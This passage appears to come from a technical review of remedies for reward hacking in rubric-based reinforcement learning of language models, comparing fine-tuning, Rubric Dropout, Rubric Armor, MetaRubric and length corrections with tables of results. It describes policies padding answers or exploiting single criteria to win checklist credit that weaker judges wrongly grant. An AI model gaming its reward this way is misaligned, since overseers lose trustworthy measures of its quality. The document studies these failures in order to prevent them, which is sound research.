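Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce finished answers, without using a reward. The researchers fine-tuned the 4B model on about 26,000 answers released with the RubricHub checklists. Appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3, and the model's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria matched the grouped policy's. For the 8B model, appropriateness rose from 62.5 to 75.6. No reinforcement learning run in the study did as well on appropriateness.

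RubricHub had chosen each of these answers as the best of six by rubric score, so this training also involved some selection by checklist. Picking from six candidates is much weaker pressure than 300 steps of reinforcement learning, and it can't produce a style that none of the candidates has. The policy also learns from answers it didn't write, which may show better medical judgment than its own. The result makes it unlikely that the medical prompts caused the damage, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the sum.

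Fine-tuning lowered scores on other benchmarks. The 4B model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and the 8B model lost 12.0 on GPQA-Diamond, where training on the summed or grouped reward raised the score by about seven. The study does not report the length of the fine-tuned model's medical answers. Its answers on writing benchmarks were 19% to 55% longer than those of the model trained on the grouped reward, so fine-tuning is not a reliable way to get short answers.

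### Hiding part of the checklist

*Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. It doesn't change the criteria themselves or their weights. Within a step, all answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria. The random removal is meant to stop the policy from relying on a trick that satisfies one particular criterion every time.

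The experiments used Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy every 20 steps on other benchmarks. The table gives the 8B model's averages over steps 400 to 600. "Wrongly credited" means the training judge accepted a criterion and the stronger judge rejected it.

| Share of criteria hidden | Medical score | Medical criteria wrongly credited | Science score | Science criteria wrongly credited |
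|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4% | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9% | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2% | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Hiding criteria slowed the late decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the ordinary run fell 21.5 points from its peak, while the run with half the criteria hidden fell 16.4. Their peaks were similar, so stopping the ordinary run near its peak would have avoided most of the decline, but finding that point requires the stronger judge. Most settings had only one training run.

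These scores also come from checklists, so they mainly test whether the policy really met its criteria. The paper did not include length among its outcomes. Its closest measure of readability is the share of HealthBench communication criteria that the 8B model met at step 600. That share rose from 35.4% to 37.6% with 30% of criteria hidden and to 35.9% with 50% hidden. The paper says that every science answer from late in the ordinary run hit the generation limit, but it gives no comparable figure for the dropout runs.

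Dropout should have little effect on padding, because on average it shrinks every criterion's contribution by the same factor, which GRPO largely cancels. The remaining effect is noise, which is greatest for an answer whose lead comes from a single criterion. If dropout hides each criterion with probability one half, an answer that leads only through a trick on one criterion of weight 6 loses that lead half the time. A padded answer that leads on six criteria of weight 1 loses its whole lead only once in 64 draws. Dropout should therefore disrupt a single trick much more than broad padding.

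Randomly dropping criteria could still strengthen an overall-quality item that always stayed in the reward. In a checklist of 25 criteria weighted 1 each, an overall item of weight 6.25 makes up 20% of the total. If half the ordinary criteria are dropped, its share rises to a third. Padding that satisfies six more criteria on the full checklist would then get credit for three on average, and it would stop raising the reward once it lowered the overall item's pass rate by 48 percentage points instead of 96. The medical experiment measured a fall of only 27.7 points, so dropout would help but not be enough. *Rubric Dropout* lists never-dropped criteria as an untested variant.

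Block Dropout, a refinement in the same paper, hides similarly worded criteria at the same time, so that a near-duplicate of a hidden criterion can't keep rewarding the same behaviour. It raised scores from the stronger judge by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The paper also tested giving more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differed most. This scored 27.0 in medicine, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training, so neither study found that reweighting helped.

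### Repairing criteria before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, finding and repairing loopholes in each rubric before training. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. A second model, which doesn't see the criteria, checks that the fault is real and serious. A third revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds per prompt, stopping after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

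The researchers trained three small policies on 2,000 everyday prompts. The next table shows Qwen2.5-7B's win rates on AlpacaEval, with and without a correction for length, and its communication score on difficult HealthBench cases.

| Training rubric | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 27.7% | 28.9% | 52.7 |
| Written directly from the prompt | 32.9% | 30.2% | 53.2 |
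| Refined with the method of *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0% | 31.9% | 51.2 |
| Attacked and repaired | 39.6% | 33.6% | 56.3 |

The repaired rubrics gave the best length-controlled win rate and the best communication score for all three policies. This is better evidence on readability than *Rubric Dropout* offers. Yang and colleagues conclude that the policies improved by completing the task properly, not by writing longer answers. The 7B results only partly support that conclusion, because the gain over the untrained model shrinks from 11.9 points to 4.7 after the length correction. With Qwen2.5-3B, the correction made almost no difference.

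It's unclear how much the repairs themselves restrained padding. A successful attack must expose a substantial failure, and the paper's examples are factual errors, such as placing Paris in Asia, so a correct but wordy answer might not qualify. The rubrics were also short, with four or five criteria on the one benchmark where the paper gives an average. This gives a policy fewer chances to gain points by padding than the 30 or so criteria in the medical studies.

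### Revising criteria during training

Attacks before training have to anticipate what the policy will do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* instead adds criteria during training, by comparing the policy's answers with reference answers. Yang and colleagues object that such methods react only to behaviour the policy has already shown. This matters less for padding, which appears early and is easy to see. A more serious concern is that if the model making the comparison prefers the longer answer, it may propose more things to include, and the checklist would grow along with the answers.

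*MetaRubric* rewords existing criteria and adjusts their weights between stages of training. A change from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location" prevents credit for a vague remark. Each revision must preserve the original requirement, however, so this process can't introduce a demand for focus that the rubric lacked. That demand comes from a separate factor that multiplies the rubric reward by

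$$\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

where $Q$ is the lowest of three marks between 0 and 1, for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer with $Q=0$ loses half its rubric reward. If a focused answer has a checklist score of 0.40 and a padded one 0.64, marks of 0.9 and 0.1 would reverse their order, giving 0.38 and 0.35. A smaller difference in marks might not.

With Qwen3-4B, the full method scored 13.0 for accuracy on difficult HealthBench cases, up from 10.6 with GRPO on a fixed rubric. The paper doesn't report length or readability, and every version tested included the factor for focus, so that factor's own effect is unknown. Retraining from scratch on the final revised rubric gave an accuracy score of only 9.0, so developers may be unable to save work by revising a rubric once and reusing it.

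### Correcting the score for length

Evaluators can also adjust for length without changing the training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark of real clinician chats, as one of the evaluations that now penalize longer answers. Correcting for length makes it harder to present padding as progress. In the AlpacaEval results above, the correction moved the repaired rubrics from just behind the *Chasing the Tail* method to clearly ahead. It affects the model itself only if developers also put it in the reward or use it to choose which version to release.

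A length penalty in the reward would have to outweigh the points that padding earns. In the example above, padding adds 0.24 to the checklist score. If it also lengthens the answer from 3,000 to 11,700 characters, the penalty would need to exceed 0.028 per thousand characters. It would also penalize useful paragraphs as much as useless ones of the same length, which an overall-quality item can in principle avoid.

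The table compares the remedies. Changes in length and appropriateness are relative to the summed medical reward for the 4B model unless otherwise noted in the row. The last column covers only the studies discussed here.

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect on padding | Cost | Tested with an overall item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall item | Adds one criterion | 9% shorter, appropriateness +8.2 | One more verdict per answer | – |
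| Whole-checklist score | Replaces the sum with one mark | 9% shorter, appropriateness +10.7 | Less insight into single criteria | Yes, appropriateness 44.1 |
| Grouped criteria with failure clauses | Pays only for complete groups | 16% shorter, appropriateness +10.8 | One rewrite per prompt, some breadth | Yes, appropriateness 43.1 |
| Half the length limit | Caps answers sooner | 42% shorter, appropriateness +1.1 | Slightly lower coverage | No |
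| New weights | Favours critical criteria | 6% longer, appropriateness −0.7 | Tagging the criteria | No |
| Strong KL penalty | Keeps the policy near its start | 65% shorter, appropriateness +23.3 | Two thirds of the coverage gain | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Copies finished answers | Medical length not reported, appropriateness +40.3 | Needs good answers, lower exam scores | No |
| *Rubric Dropout* | Hides random criteria at each step | Length not reported, communication slightly better | No extra judge calls | No |
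| Attack and repair | Fixes loopholes before training | Higher length-controlled win rates than the untrained models | Several rounds of model calls per prompt | No |
| *MetaRubric* | Revises criteria and weights during training | Not reported | Extra grading and review at each stage | Includes a concision factor, never tested separately |
| Length-adjusted evaluation | Corrects test scores | Exposes padding but doesn't reduce it | May penalize useful detail | No |
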